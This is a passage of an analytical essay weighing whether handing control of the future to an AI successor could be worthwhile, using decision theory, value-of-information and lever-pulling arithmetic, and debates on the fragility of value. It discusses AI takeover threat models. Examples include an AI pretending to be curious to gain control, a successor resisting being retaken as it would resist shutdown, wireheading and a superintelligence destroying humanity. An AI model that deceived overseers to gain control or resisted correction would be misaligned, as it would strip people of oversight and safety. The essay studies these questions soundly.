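In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In 2025, after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that an instruction can misfire badly, but it is weak evidence about what a successor would want, because an instruction placed before a conversation is very different from a goal instilled by training. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that really cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, since free and healthy people are not an efficient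 means of producing truths.

Musk's plan would raise g only if people carried it out correctly. But if every superintelligence came to value curiosity, it would not matter whether anyone had planned for it.

### Exploring only as a means

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could seek information without delighting in discovery. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it when the benefit justified the effort. They say the convergence argument wrongly assumes that a mind either delights in discovery or never investigates anything.

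Economists and computer scientists call this benefit the value of information. Bostrom gives the standard definition in a footnote:

value of information = expected value of the best decision made with it − expected value of the best decision made without it

Under this definition, information never has negative value, and information that could not change any decision has no value. Bostrom notes that the definition assumes, among other things, that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake. An agent that did would also count knowledge itself as a benefit, so it might spend resources to learn something useless.

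A supporter of convergence can object that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise in advance. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure, while an agent that waited for a calculation to justify the digging would walk past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can think of such examples only because they already have some sense of which oddities tend to be worth investigating. An AI could study past discoveries and adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom but digging up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. It could then revise the policy as it learned which investigations proved useful.

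Such a policy might work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People once enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students find the physics of lightning dull even though it is far more useful. An AI that already investigated whatever was worth investigating would have little reason to make itself enjoy the process. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding that enjoyment to taking a drug that makes a person delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening the door is a useful step towards buying groceries, but the drug would not improve the shopping, and it might lead the person to keep opening and closing the door instead.

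The need for rules of thumb does not settle whether a superintelligence would value curiosity for its own sake. An agent too limited to calculate the value of every investigation will need such rules, and a built-in taste for novelty is one. But an agent can follow a rule of thumb without valuing it, and drop it when it finds a better one.

### Ten levers

A standard problem in decision theory shows how much exploration an agent needs if it only cares about the results. An agent faces ten levers and has 1,000 pulls. Each lever gives a fixed reward that the agent does not know in advance, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

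A sensible plan is to try each lever once and use the other 990 pulls on the best one. The ten trials yield an average of 0.5 points each. The best of ten such levers yields an average of 10/11, or about 0.91, points per pull, so the plan earns 5 + 900 = 905 points on average. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Plan | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| Pick one lever and stay with it | 500 |
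| Try each lever once, then pull only the best | 905 |
| Try each once, then pull a random lever a tenth of the time | 865 |
| Give every lever 100 pulls | 500 |

An agent that never explores does as badly as one that never stops exploring. In the third plan, a permanent taste for variety lowers the score by about 40 points. An agent that enjoyed the variety enough would consider it worth the lost points.

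An agent can decide when to stop exploring by calculating the value of information, and this calculation doesn't involve wonder or delight. Suppose the agent has tried nine levers, the best yields 0.9 per pull, and 991 pulls remain. Trying the tenth lever loses 0.4 on average, because its expected yield is 0.5. There is a 10 per cent chance that the tenth lever is better than the other nine, and if it is, it will be better by 0.05 on average. The expected improvement is therefore 0.005 per pull, or 4.95 over the remaining 990 pulls. This is far more than 0.4, so the agent should try the lever. With only 50 pulls left, the expected improvement would be about 0.25, and the agent should not try it.

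Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake it can. Since it cannot calculate the perfect recipe, it has to experiment. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years using up one of them to make every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. When further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat them until the end of time, understanding that a human would find this boring but not caring.

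This future begins with more experimentation than humans have ever done, but exploration uses only a billionth of the galaxies. In the lever problem, trying each of the ten levers once takes 1 per cent of 1,000 pulls but 0.001 per cent of a million. If the number of options is fixed, the longer the future, the smaller the share of it spent exploring.

An agent would need to recheck levers whose payoffs changed from time to time, and if it had rivals, it would have to keep studying them. In a changing or competitive world, it could therefore keep exploring as a means to its goals for a long time. A successor with secure control of the future would face fewer surprises and so have less reason to explore. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

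### Whether training leaves a final goal behind

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may absorb some instrumental strategies as final goals, just as humans did. If developers reward an AI early on for exploring at random, it may develop its own instincts and desires about what to investigate. One agent trained where keys were scarce went on to collect spare keys, a small example of a means turning into something like an end. Language models could also pick up curiosity from human writing, which is full of admiration for it.

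On the other side, developers mostly want finished work, so training that rewards results will tend to discourage an AI from wasting computing time on irrelevant investigations. The better the AI is at planning, the less it needs a taste for exploration to do well. Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident that an AI would not have the human form of curiosity, in which an urge to investigate is tied to pleasure, pride and admiration for curiosity in others. They are less confident that it would have no final goal of this general kind.

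Researchers could test whether an AI is curious for its own sake by offering it information that cannot affect any of its decisions. An AI that explores only as a means to other goals should give up no resources for the information, while one that is curious for its own sake should sometimes do so. The test would not be decisive, because an AI that follows a crude rule of thumb might overvalue the information by mistake. The evidence would be more convincing if the AI still made the trade after the researchers had explained that the information was useless and checked that it understood.

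### Whether the agent would keep it

Bostrom argues that agents protect their final goals. If so, an agent that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to start valuing discovery for its own sake, because it would expect to make fewer paperclips as a result. Intelligence alone therefore gives an agent without curiosity no reason to add it. But an agent that already values discovery for its own sake would have the same kind of reason to keep that goal, since it would expect to make fewer discoveries without it.

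An agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom observes that people sometimes decide to have a child before they care much about children, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. He also allows that an agent might change its goals because others have preferences about them. If people would hand control only to a curious AI, for example, an AI might make itself curious to gain control, or it might just pretend to be curious.

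Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is consistent with agents protecting their goals if the AI does not value curiosity for its own sake. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, each of which could make one paperclip worth 1 point by its own standard, and its curiosity uses 10 units on investigations that do not help it make paperclips. If it places no value on the discoveries, it removes the drive, because doing so raises its total from 90 points to 100. If each unit of investigation is worth 2 points to it, removing the drive would be a mistake, because keeping it gives 90 + 20 = 110 points.

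Efficiency is therefore a reason to replace a habit of exploring, but not to give up discovery as a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to do the work in an emotional way. It is harder to say whether training would produce the habit or the final goal, and it could also produce something in between. If each unit of investigation were worth only 0.5 points, the AI would still value discovery but would use all its resources to make paperclips, and its future would contain no more exploration than that of an AI with no curiosity.

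An agent might also revise a half-formed drive when it reflects on what it wants. Bostrom's argument doesn't determine whether it would then remove its curiosity as a quirk or keep it as part of what it cares about. People also differ in how they regard their own curiosity, and some regret the hours they spend on puzzles.

### The chance of a curious successor

The claim that every superintelligence would value curiosity does not survive these objections. What remains is a probability that depends on how developers train the AI. Among successors whose other goals are worthless, let d be the probability that training leaves curiosity as a final goal, r the probability that a successor keeps it and acts on it, and n the probability that a successor without it acquires it later. Then

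P(curious) = d × r + (1 − d) × n

Convergence would require both r and n to be close to 1. Bostrom's argument suggests that n is small, say 0.02. There is so little evidence on d and r that one might put d anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 and r anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a curious successor then ranges from about 12 to 64 per cent.

If curiosity were enough to make any of these futures worthwhile, which is a generous assumption, the low end of the range (0.12) would raise g from 0.37 to 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.12, or about 0.44. Handing over control would then be worth 44 in the worst case, so maxmin would still favour keeping control, which is worth 60.

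For g to exceed 0.6, the probability of a curious successor would have to be above about 37 per cent in the worst case. If r could be as low as 0.5, d would have to be at least 0.72. If researchers showed that AIs with a real taste for discovery kept it and acted on it 90 per cent of the time, a d of about 0.4 would be enough. Evidence for either value of d would have to come from studying how training shapes an AI's goals, because greater intelligence does not by itself increase d.

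## Whether a complex or conscious successor would be worth having

A successor's curiosity would support a handover only if the future it produced had some value. Some prominent people in AI expect almost any intelligent successor to produce such a future. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans also succeeded earlier species. It also cites a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

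Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to building it soon because it would probably leave the galaxies with no one who could enjoy them. People on both sides can therefore agree that humans are not the only beings who matter and still disagree about whether a successor's goals would be worthless.

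### Three accounts of a good life

Forethought's *Better Futures* describes the three main philosophical accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only good and bad experiences matter. Preference-satisfaction theorists think that a life goes well when a being gets what it wants. Objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, whether or not they bring pleasure.

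Today these accounts mostly lead to the same advice, because health, money and education make people better off according to all of them. Forethought argues that they would diverge in a civilisation that could design its own inhabitants. Its example is a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might consider this close to the best possible future, while an objective-list theorist might think it had lost almost everything of value.

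A hedonist would consider a successor's goal worthless if nobody feels anything good while the successor pursues it, or if suffering cancels out the good. An objective-list theorist would consider it worthless if nobody ends up with any of the goods on the list.

The preference account is harder to apply, because a successful successor gets what it wants. If the preferences of a machine that feels nothing count, even a paperclip-maker's goal has some worth. People who find this absurd can count only the preferences of conscious beings. They can also count the number of satisfied beings rather than the amount of matter each one rearranges. A single mind that turns a galaxy into paperclips might then add no more value than one satisfied stamp collector.

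### Conscious paperclip-makers

Suppose a successor is a civilisation of AIs, each of which feels real satisfaction whenever it makes a paperclip. People sympathetic to AIs with strange goals use this example to argue that an arbitrary goal need not produce a worthless future. Many human goals look arbitrary too. There is nothing especially noble about a luxury wristwatch, but it can still be good that someone who longs for one enjoys getting it.

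The example is a reason not to call a future worthless just because it contains a lot of paperclips. A hedonist should count the paperclip-makers' satisfaction, and so should someone who counts the preferences of conscious beings. An objective-list theorist might also value things such as the paperclip-makers' knowledge of metallurgy or friendships at work.

One alignment researcher is much less hopeful. The researcher thinks an automated PepsiCo is just as realistic as AIs that make their own kind of art. It would spread through the universe and maximise profit, or some descendant of profit that no longer serves any purpose. A future like this might have value, but that is hardly obvious.

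On this view, what a successor wants matters far more than what it experiences. A successor uses its resources to get what it wants, and if it does not want anyone to be happy, any happiness is a by-product. Let u be the share of its resources that goes to running conscious minds, and e the value those minds get from each unit of resources, as a fraction of the most that anyone could get. By a hedonist's standard, and with the best future worth 100,

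value = 100 × u × e

If a tenth of the resources runs conscious workers, and their experience is 5 per cent as good as it could be, the future is worth 0.5. If both figures are 80 per cent, the future is worth 64, slightly more than the 60 from keeping control. Nobody knows either figure, but a successor that cares only about paperclips has no reason to raise them. If unconscious machines could make paperclips with fewer resources, the successor would replace its conscious workers.

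The value of e could even be negative. Pain evolved because it helps to control behaviour, and an indifferent successor might build workers that feel pain if that was the most efficient way to make them work well. Intelligent workers might not need pain, since they could foresee damage and avoid it, but fear and stress might still be useful. A future with suffering workers could be worse than an empty one, which would raise the threshold for g above 0.6.

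Defenders of strange successors can fairly answer that an AI might want pleasure for itself. It would then have every reason to make its experiences as good as possible, and a hedonist shouldn't care that its motive was selfish. But an AI that wants pleasure does not have a worthless goal by a hedonist's standard. The amount of value would also depend on whether it wanted many happy minds or only one.

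The researcher also separates two claims that people easily confuse: that we should treat a conscious AI well, and that we should be glad for it to do whatever it wants with the universe. Someone can believe that mistreating an AI would be a terrible wrong and still refuse to hand it control, just as people can care about a stranger's welfare without making the stranger their heir. The confusion could become dangerous if companies build AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, because anyone who questions handing them control might look heartless.

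When pressed for a number, the researcher guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could lower this figure to 0 or raise it above 90. In the earlier example, the probability of an unintended goal was at most 0.7. If successors with unintended goals are worth 25 on average, handing over is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25, or 47.5, in the worst case. If they are worth 0, this falls to 30, and if they are worth 90, it rises to 93. Uncertainty about what to value can therefore affect the decision as much as uncertainty about what training produces.

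### Puppet shows without an audience

Some people think that complexity is valuable in itself, and therefore that a successor with complicated goals would be worth having whatever the goals were. Soares answered them in 2023 with a parable, which *If Anyone Builds It* reprints.

Two engineers are training an AI. One doubts it will be monomaniacal. The other points out that humans would look monomaniacal to a maker of titanium cubes, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never use one for cubes. The first engineer then says that the AI's values probably won't be simple, and calls this good news "because I value complexity".

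At that moment the AI becomes superintelligent. It burns every human for fuel, tears apart the stars, and kills the young alien civilisations that live around them. It uses the energy to build galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The AI never had feelings, and it has taken itself apart because watching the shows would not produce more shows. No two puppets say the same things, and what they say depends chaotically on their surroundings. The shows are therefore complex in the technical sense, but nobody is there to see them.

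The parable is a strong argument against valuing complexity alone, because if the puppet shows seem worthless, complexity is not enough to make a future good. Someone who values complexity can reply that they meant a complex society of minds, but they would then need a reason to expect a successor to create minds as well as complexity.

Hedonists will agree that the puppet shows are worthless, since nobody enjoys them. Most objective-list theorists will agree too, because knowledge and friendship need someone to have them. The exceptions are those who accept the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one could ever look at either. They might see a little value in the dances.

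The parable is least persuasive to people who count every preference, including those of unconscious machines. The AI wanted puppet shows and got a universe of them. These people could still condemn the outcome because it frustrated the preferences of billions of humans and aliens, but they could not call the AI's goal worthless.

Soares stipulates that the AI and its puppets feel nothing. The parable is therefore no evidence that such a future is likely, and it should not worry someone who is confident that any system able to stage such shows would be conscious.

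### Whether value is fragile

An AI successor might be conscious but pursue a dull goal, such as making paperclips, or it might fill the world with varied activity that no one experiences. Each future has something people value but lacks something else, so whether it is worthless depends on how much value remains when one ingredient is missing.

In *Value is Fragile*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that losing a single part of human values can leave almost nothing of value. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but did not care whether they were real, would have those feelings without discovering anything or helping anyone. A mind that cared about everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

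Yudkowsky writes that "more than one possible 'single blow'" would destroy all value, but he does not claim that every loss would.

Forethought offers a simple model of how this could happen, in which the value of a future is the product of several factors instead of their average. Its example has six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, which would suggest a very good future, but their product is only 0.021, mainly because of the single score of 0.03.

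Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one across ordinary cases. But a powerful successor would search a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scored highest on its own goal, and the two goals might no longer agree there. In an ordinary school, for example, good exam results are a sign of good teaching, but someone who searched every possible way to get perfect results would probably end up stealing the exam papers. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal might therefore be no better than a random one when judged by the right goal.

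Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because its supporters still have to explain when and why the two goals diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific changes. Removing boredom altogether is a drastic change, and a mind that was a little more patient with repetition might create a perfectly good future.

Some people would not accept the examples. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences unconnected to reality. A hedonist has no reason to object to either. The loss of consciousness is the only one of Yudkowsky's three losses that a hedonist must regard as fatal.

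### An estimate from six traits

The optimist who gave a 90 per cent chance that successors would have a worthwhile kind of boredom also estimated the chances of five other traits. Most of the list comes from *Value is Fragile*. One trait is avoiding wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for.

| Trait | Probability | Main reason |
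|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.80 | Language models often seem to think they have experiences, though it is too early to be sure |
| Others to be with | 0.90 | Developers expect to run many AIs, and interstellar distances would split up even a single mind |
| Care for others | 0.99 | AIs that want to have fun would cooperate to have it |
| Boredom | 0.90 | Working agents need a way to break out of loops |
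| Avoids wireheading | 0.80 | Developers have to solve this problem early to get useful agents |
| Active learning | 0.90 | Successful agents choose what to learn next |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 0.46. The optimist lowered this to one third because the list leaves out some things that matter. The optimist also put a seventh trait, a feeling of free will, at 0.5, but left it out of the product after deciding that a good future might not need it. Including it would have halved the product to 0.23.

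The optimist then multiplied the probabilities that each trait would be absent:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

This is 4 in 10 million, which the optimist took as the chance of the classic paperclip future, where nothing of value remains.

### What the products assume

Multiplying the six figures as they stand gives the right answer only if the traits are independent. They probably aren't, because the same design choices could affect several traits. The optimist thinks an AI that relies mainly on searching through possible plans is less likely to be conscious than one that relies mainly on a neural network. The argument about loops applies mainly to networks that predict what comes next, so a search-based AI might also lack boredom.

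Even if we know nothing about how the traits are related, the six figures limit the possible answers. Write p₁ to p₆ for the six probabilities. Then

max(0, p₁ + … + p₆ − 5) ≤ P(all present) ≤ the smallest p

The chance that all six traits are present is between 0.29 and 0.8. It is 0.29 if no successor would lack more than one trait, because the chances of absence (0.2, 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1) then add up to a 0.71 chance that a trait is missing. It is 0.8 if consciousness and the avoidance of wireheading are always missing together, and the other four traits are missing only when those two are.

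For the chance that every trait is absent,

max(0, 1 − (p₁ + … + p₆)) ≤ P(all absent) ≤ the smallest (1 − p)

The lower limit is 0 whenever the six probabilities add up to at least 1, as they do here. The upper limit is 0.01, the chance that successors do not care about others. This is still small, but 25,000 times the optimist's figure.

A single common cause would be enough to reach that limit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that successors turn out to be pure planning machines with none of the six traits, and that in all other cases the traits are independent, at rates that keep each trait's overall probability unchanged. The chance that all six are present rises only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but the chance that all are absent rises from 4 in 10 million to 1 in 100. The figure of 4 in 10 million therefore depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

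The figure of 0.99 for care is also a problem, because a successor cannot care for others if there are none, and the optimist gives that a 10 per cent chance. So 0.99 makes sense only as the chance of care if others exist. The first product is unaffected, since 0.9 × 0.99 is then the chance of having both others and care. But the second product, the chance that every trait is absent, is wrong, because a successor with no others is certain to lack care. The corrected chance is 4 in 100,000 if the remaining traits are independent, and as much as 10 per cent if they are not.

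### One missing trait or all of them

The two products apply under different assumptions. If losing any one trait would make the future worthless, g is the probability that all six are present. If the future is worthless only when all six are missing, g is 1 minus the probability that all are absent. The table uses the optimist's original figures and includes some positions between these two.

| What would make the future worthless | g if traits are independent | Lowest possible g | Highest possible g |
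|---|---|---|---|
| Losing any of the six | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Losing consciousness, boredom or the avoidance of wireheading | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Losing consciousness or the avoidance of wireheading | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Losing consciousness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Losing all six | more than 0.999 | 0.99 | 1 |

Handing over beats keeping control only if g exceeds 0.6. If any single loss is fatal, handing over is worth 46 if the losses are independent and 29 in the worst case, so keeping control is the better choice under maxmin. If only the loss of all six is fatal, handing over is worth at least 99, or at least 90 with the correction for care. The same six guesses about AI can therefore support either decision, depending on how fragile value is.

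The second row of the table corresponds to Yudkowsky's three examples, and its g is just under 0.6 even with independence. The fourth row is closer to a hedonist's view, but it is too generous because a conscious successor might not be happy.

A critic of the estimate also objects that a population of AIs could have all six traits and still want nothing from the universe except paperclips. The AIs could be conscious, care for one another, avoid loops, keep learning and make real paperclips instead of faking the count. A hedonist might not mind such a future, but a person who finds it worthless has to set g lower than the first row suggests.

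### Partly valuable futures

So far each successor has been worth either 100 or 0, but a future with one trait missing might be worth something in between. Let v be the average value of a successor that has some but not all of the traits. If the traits are independent, handing over is worth about 46 + 0.54v, which exceeds 60 when v is above about 26. In the least favourable case, handing over is worth 29 + 0.71v, which exceeds 60 when v is above about 44.

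Someone who rejects fragility might give a successor a sixth of the full value for each trait it has. With an expected 5.29 of the six traits, handing over is then worth 100 × 5.29/6, or about 88. This holds even if the traits are correlated, because the average of a sum does not depend on whether its parts are independent. A successor with five of the traits and none of the sixth would be worth about 83 on this view, but 0 under Forethought's model, which multiplies the factors.

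Giving a successor only partial value can also count against the handover. The optimist guessed that a future run by a recognisable successor species would be about 70 per cent as valuable as one in which humans had done the same things. If such a successor is worth 70 instead of 100, and a successor that lacks any of the traits is still worth 0, g must exceed 60/70, or about 0.86, for handing over to beat keeping control, which is worth 60. This is above 0.8, the highest chance of a successor having all six traits that the optimist's figures allow. The optimist still favoured taking the risk, but valued the alternative differently because it was a long pause in AI development that might end in nuclear war.

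## The same standard applied to a future in human hands

The optimist's willingness to take the risk depended on how badly the alternative might go, but the running example values keeping control at 60 under every prior, so all the uncertainty is about the successor. Nobody has observed either an AI or humans running the far future, so a standard loose enough to admit pessimistic priors about successors may also admit pessimistic priors about people.

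### Two uncertain futures

Suppose keeping control is worth 60 only with probability h, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then 60h, and that of handing over is still 100g. With a single prior, handing over is better if g exceeds 0.6h. Under maxmin, if the lowest g is 0.37, as in the earlier worst case, keeping control is better only if the lowest h is above about 0.62.

If the credal set admits every prior about both futures, the worst case for each has value 0, so maxmin ranks them equally. A person who kept control only because nobody could rule out a worthless successor then has no reason to keep it, since nobody can rule out a worthless human future either.

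Contamination, which mixes a best guess with any other prior, gives a more definite answer. Suppose the best guess is 0.9 for both g and h, and the other prior gets 40 per cent of the weight. The lowest value of both g and h is 0.54. In the worst case, keeping control is worth 32.4 and handing over is worth 54, so maxmin favours handing over. It favoured keeping control when that was worth a guaranteed 60.

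When both sides have a worst outcome of 0 and equal contamination, the contamination shrinks both expected values by the same proportion. The option ahead on the best guess, here 90 against 54, therefore stays ahead, so this reversal has little to do with humans or AIs. Maxmin can rank the options differently from the best guess only if the two sides differ in how much contamination they get or how bad their worst outcomes are.

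The result also depends on payoffs chosen for illustration. The table keeps the payoff of a worthwhile successor at 100 and the lowest g and h at 0.54, and varies the other values.

| Good human future | Bad human future | Worthless successor | Keep control | Hand over | Maxmin verdict | Verdict if every prior is admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 32.4 | 54 | hand over | tie |
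| 100 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 | tie | tie |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 41.6 | 54 | hand over | keep control |
| 60 | 0 | −50 | 32.4 | 31 | keep control | keep control |
| 60 | −50 | 0 | 9.4 | 54 | hand over | hand over |

Someone who thinks even a disappointing human future would contain many decent lives might choose the third row, while someone who fears permanent tyranny more than an empty universe might choose the last row.

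### How much a human future could miss

*Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, argues that humanity could survive, grow rich and still lose most of the value it might have achieved. Its main author, the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that if humanity avoids catastrophe, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. His earlier estimate was below 1 per cent.

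One of the essays describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living on Earth or beyond it, who can do almost anything they like without harming others and have ended war and restored nature. However, a flourishing civilisation that filled a galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as one that stayed in the solar system. The utopia might also treat digital minds as property. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and change society in ways that people who prize distinctively human values would consider disastrous. Forethought argues that no choice is safe on all of these views, without saying which view is right.

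People might still reach a small target if they aimed at it. Forethought doubts that most people would aim at it, even with superintelligent advisers. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles, and people who reflect on their values for long enough could diverge in the same way. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people prefer not to act on them. If there are none, little would lead different people to the same answer.

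Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values, but bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources is used to carry out threats, and the harm counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of good. The future would then have negative value, even if everyone used the other 99 per cent perfectly.

Some utilitarians doubt that human preferences serve impartial value even roughly. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most want comfort for themselves and their families, and the other conscious creatures they bring into existence are often raised for food. If companies built AI workers that shared human preferences, whether those workers were conscious would probably still depend on cost, as it would in a civilisation run by AIs with other preferences. So an impartial utilitarian has no obvious reason to expect more happiness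 from the human future.

These arguments lower the value of keeping control, but most of them lower the value of a successor too. An AI that shared most human values could also choose the wrong population size or mistreat digital minds. If a good human future is worth 6 and a good successor 10, instead of 60 and 100, the ratio is the same. They favour a handover only if the successor is more likely than humans to aim at the target, as Bentham's Bulldog expects of AIs that reflect on ethics. MacAskill's figure is an average over many futures, so it does not mean that h is between 0.05 and 0.1.

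A human future could also go wrong if one person or a small group used AI to seize power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a future AI would probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human. It describes current models as more patient, honest and selfless than people, but adds that more training for economic output could make later models less nice.

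### Whether people know enough about humans

The natural reply is that there is far more evidence about human values than about successors' values. Humans are conscious, most love their children, and few want to fill the universe with paperclips. If this evidence is strong enough to rule out low values of h, it justifies a narrower set for humans, which is what a defender of human control needs.

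According to the forum version of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, AI values are better in expectation than the average person's but enormously uncertain, whereas human values may vary within a fairly narrow range. Suppose, for example, that AI values average 70 on some scale with a standard deviation of 30, and human values average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. Two standard deviations below average, the AI scores 10 and the human 40. Someone who cares about bad cases would therefore not choose the AI, despite its higher average.

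The difference in evidence has to be large to change the verdict in the two-sided example. With no contamination on the human side, keeping control is worth 54, so it wins only if contamination on the AI side is above 40 per cent. If contamination on the AI side is 50 per cent, handing over is worth 45, and keeping control wins only if contamination on the human side is below about 17 per cent.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence about ordinary people applies to whoever would control a human future. *Better Futures* points out that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so a narrow spread among randomly chosen people is weak evidence about the few who gain power.

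Human values could change a great deal as well. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own preferences and choose those of their children. This raises the same question of continuity as the evidence from language models. Let k be the probability that the values people have now survive these changes. If they do, suppose h is 0.9, and if they don't, suppose it is 0.37, the earlier worst case for a successor. Then

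h = k × 0.9 + (1 − k) × 0.37

For h to exceed 0.62, k must be above about 0.47. We can learn a lot about the 0.9 from the long record of human behaviour, but much less about k, because nobody in that record could rewrite their own preferences.

Defenders of human control often assume that humans would come to agree if they had good conditions for reflection, while AIs would reach different values. Forethought considers this less plausible than two alternatives. One is that hardly any beings with different starting preferences would agree. The other is that something about the world or the arguments would lead many humans, aliens and AIs to much the same values. On either alternative, g and h would tend to rise and fall together. If they were always equal and never 0, handing over control would be better on every prior, since 100g would be more than 60h. Even E-admissibility and maximality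 would then rule out keeping control, though only because the example values a good successor more highly than a good human future.

This argument is much less persuasive to someone who mainly wants people alive today and their descendants to live decent lives, because that doesn't require humanity to find the best use of every galaxy. The evidence that humans want to survive and look after their families is directly relevant to this aim, and it may be enough to exclude the lowest values of h. That evidence is much less relevant to an impartial utilitarian, who would count a small and contented human civilisation as an enormous missed opportunity.

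### Keeping the choice open

A second reply is that people who keep control can still change their minds, which may be impossible after a handover. The discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* includes the argument that humans who remain in charge can always create AIs with the preferences they want later. This is an argument from option value, the extra value of an action that leaves other choices available. It makes keeping control worth more, because a human future might include a good handover, but it gives no reason to think a low h is unreasonable, so the credal set doesn't change.

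Suppose people wait until they know for certain whether a successor's goals are worthwhile, and hand over only if they are. Let r be the probability that they are still able and willing to do this. If r does not depend on how the human future is going, keeping control is worth

60h + r × g × (100 − 60h)

If g and h are both 0.54, this equals 32.4 + 36.5r, which is more than the 54 from handing over now if r is above about 0.59.

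But r probably does depend on how the human future is going. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this objection to a similar argument about preventing human extinction, namely that future people could decide for themselves whether to spread through space. If a civilisation is on course to create vast suffering, its leaders are unlikely to use the option wisely.

In the example, suppose the overall chance that people use the option well is 54 per cent. If that chance is the same in good and bad human futures, keeping control is worth about 52. If people use the option well in every good human future and in no bad one, the overall chance is still 54 per cent, but keeping control is worth only about 44. The option then raises the value of many futures from 60 to 100, but improves none of the futures worth 0.

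Under the look-alike hypothesis, waiting would also add little unless people found better ways to inspect a successor's goals.

Humans may also lose control before anyone uses the option. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice may have less effect on what happens as AIs replace human workers and human thinking. A society could lose control this way even if it had decided to keep it.

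Power that stayed with humans might not stay open to revision either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that particular values and distributions of power could become effectively permanent within our lifetimes. *Better Futures* describes how a world government assured of only ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, then use those to secure forty more. Its leaders could have an AI enforce their constitution, and keep copies of the original AI to check that later versions had not drifted. If rulers did not age, one of the main ways in which regimes have ended would disappear.

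Bentham's Bulldog therefore applies the same objection to human control. Leaving power with humans might also be irreversible, and it isn't obvious why leaving it with humans, when it may later pass to AIs, is safer than giving it to AIs, when it may later pass back.

For now, keeping control is probably easier to reverse than handing it over. If humans could take control back from a worthless successor with probability q, the worst case for handing over in the example would rise from 54 to 54 + 14.9q. But the successor would be very capable, and it would have a strong motive to stop them, for the same reason that it would avoid being shut down. A human dictator would have the same motive, but would be easier to remove while dictators still grow old, depend on supporters and face rivals.

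The value of that advantage depends on r, which is also uncertain. If the credal set includes r = 0, the option adds nothing to the worst case for keeping control. But r depends partly on what people do in the meantime. Forethought recommends preventing any one group from taking permanent power after advanced AI arrives, and making important commitments explicitly temporary. Such measures could justify a higher minimum for r, even if nobody learned anything from them about what a successor would want.
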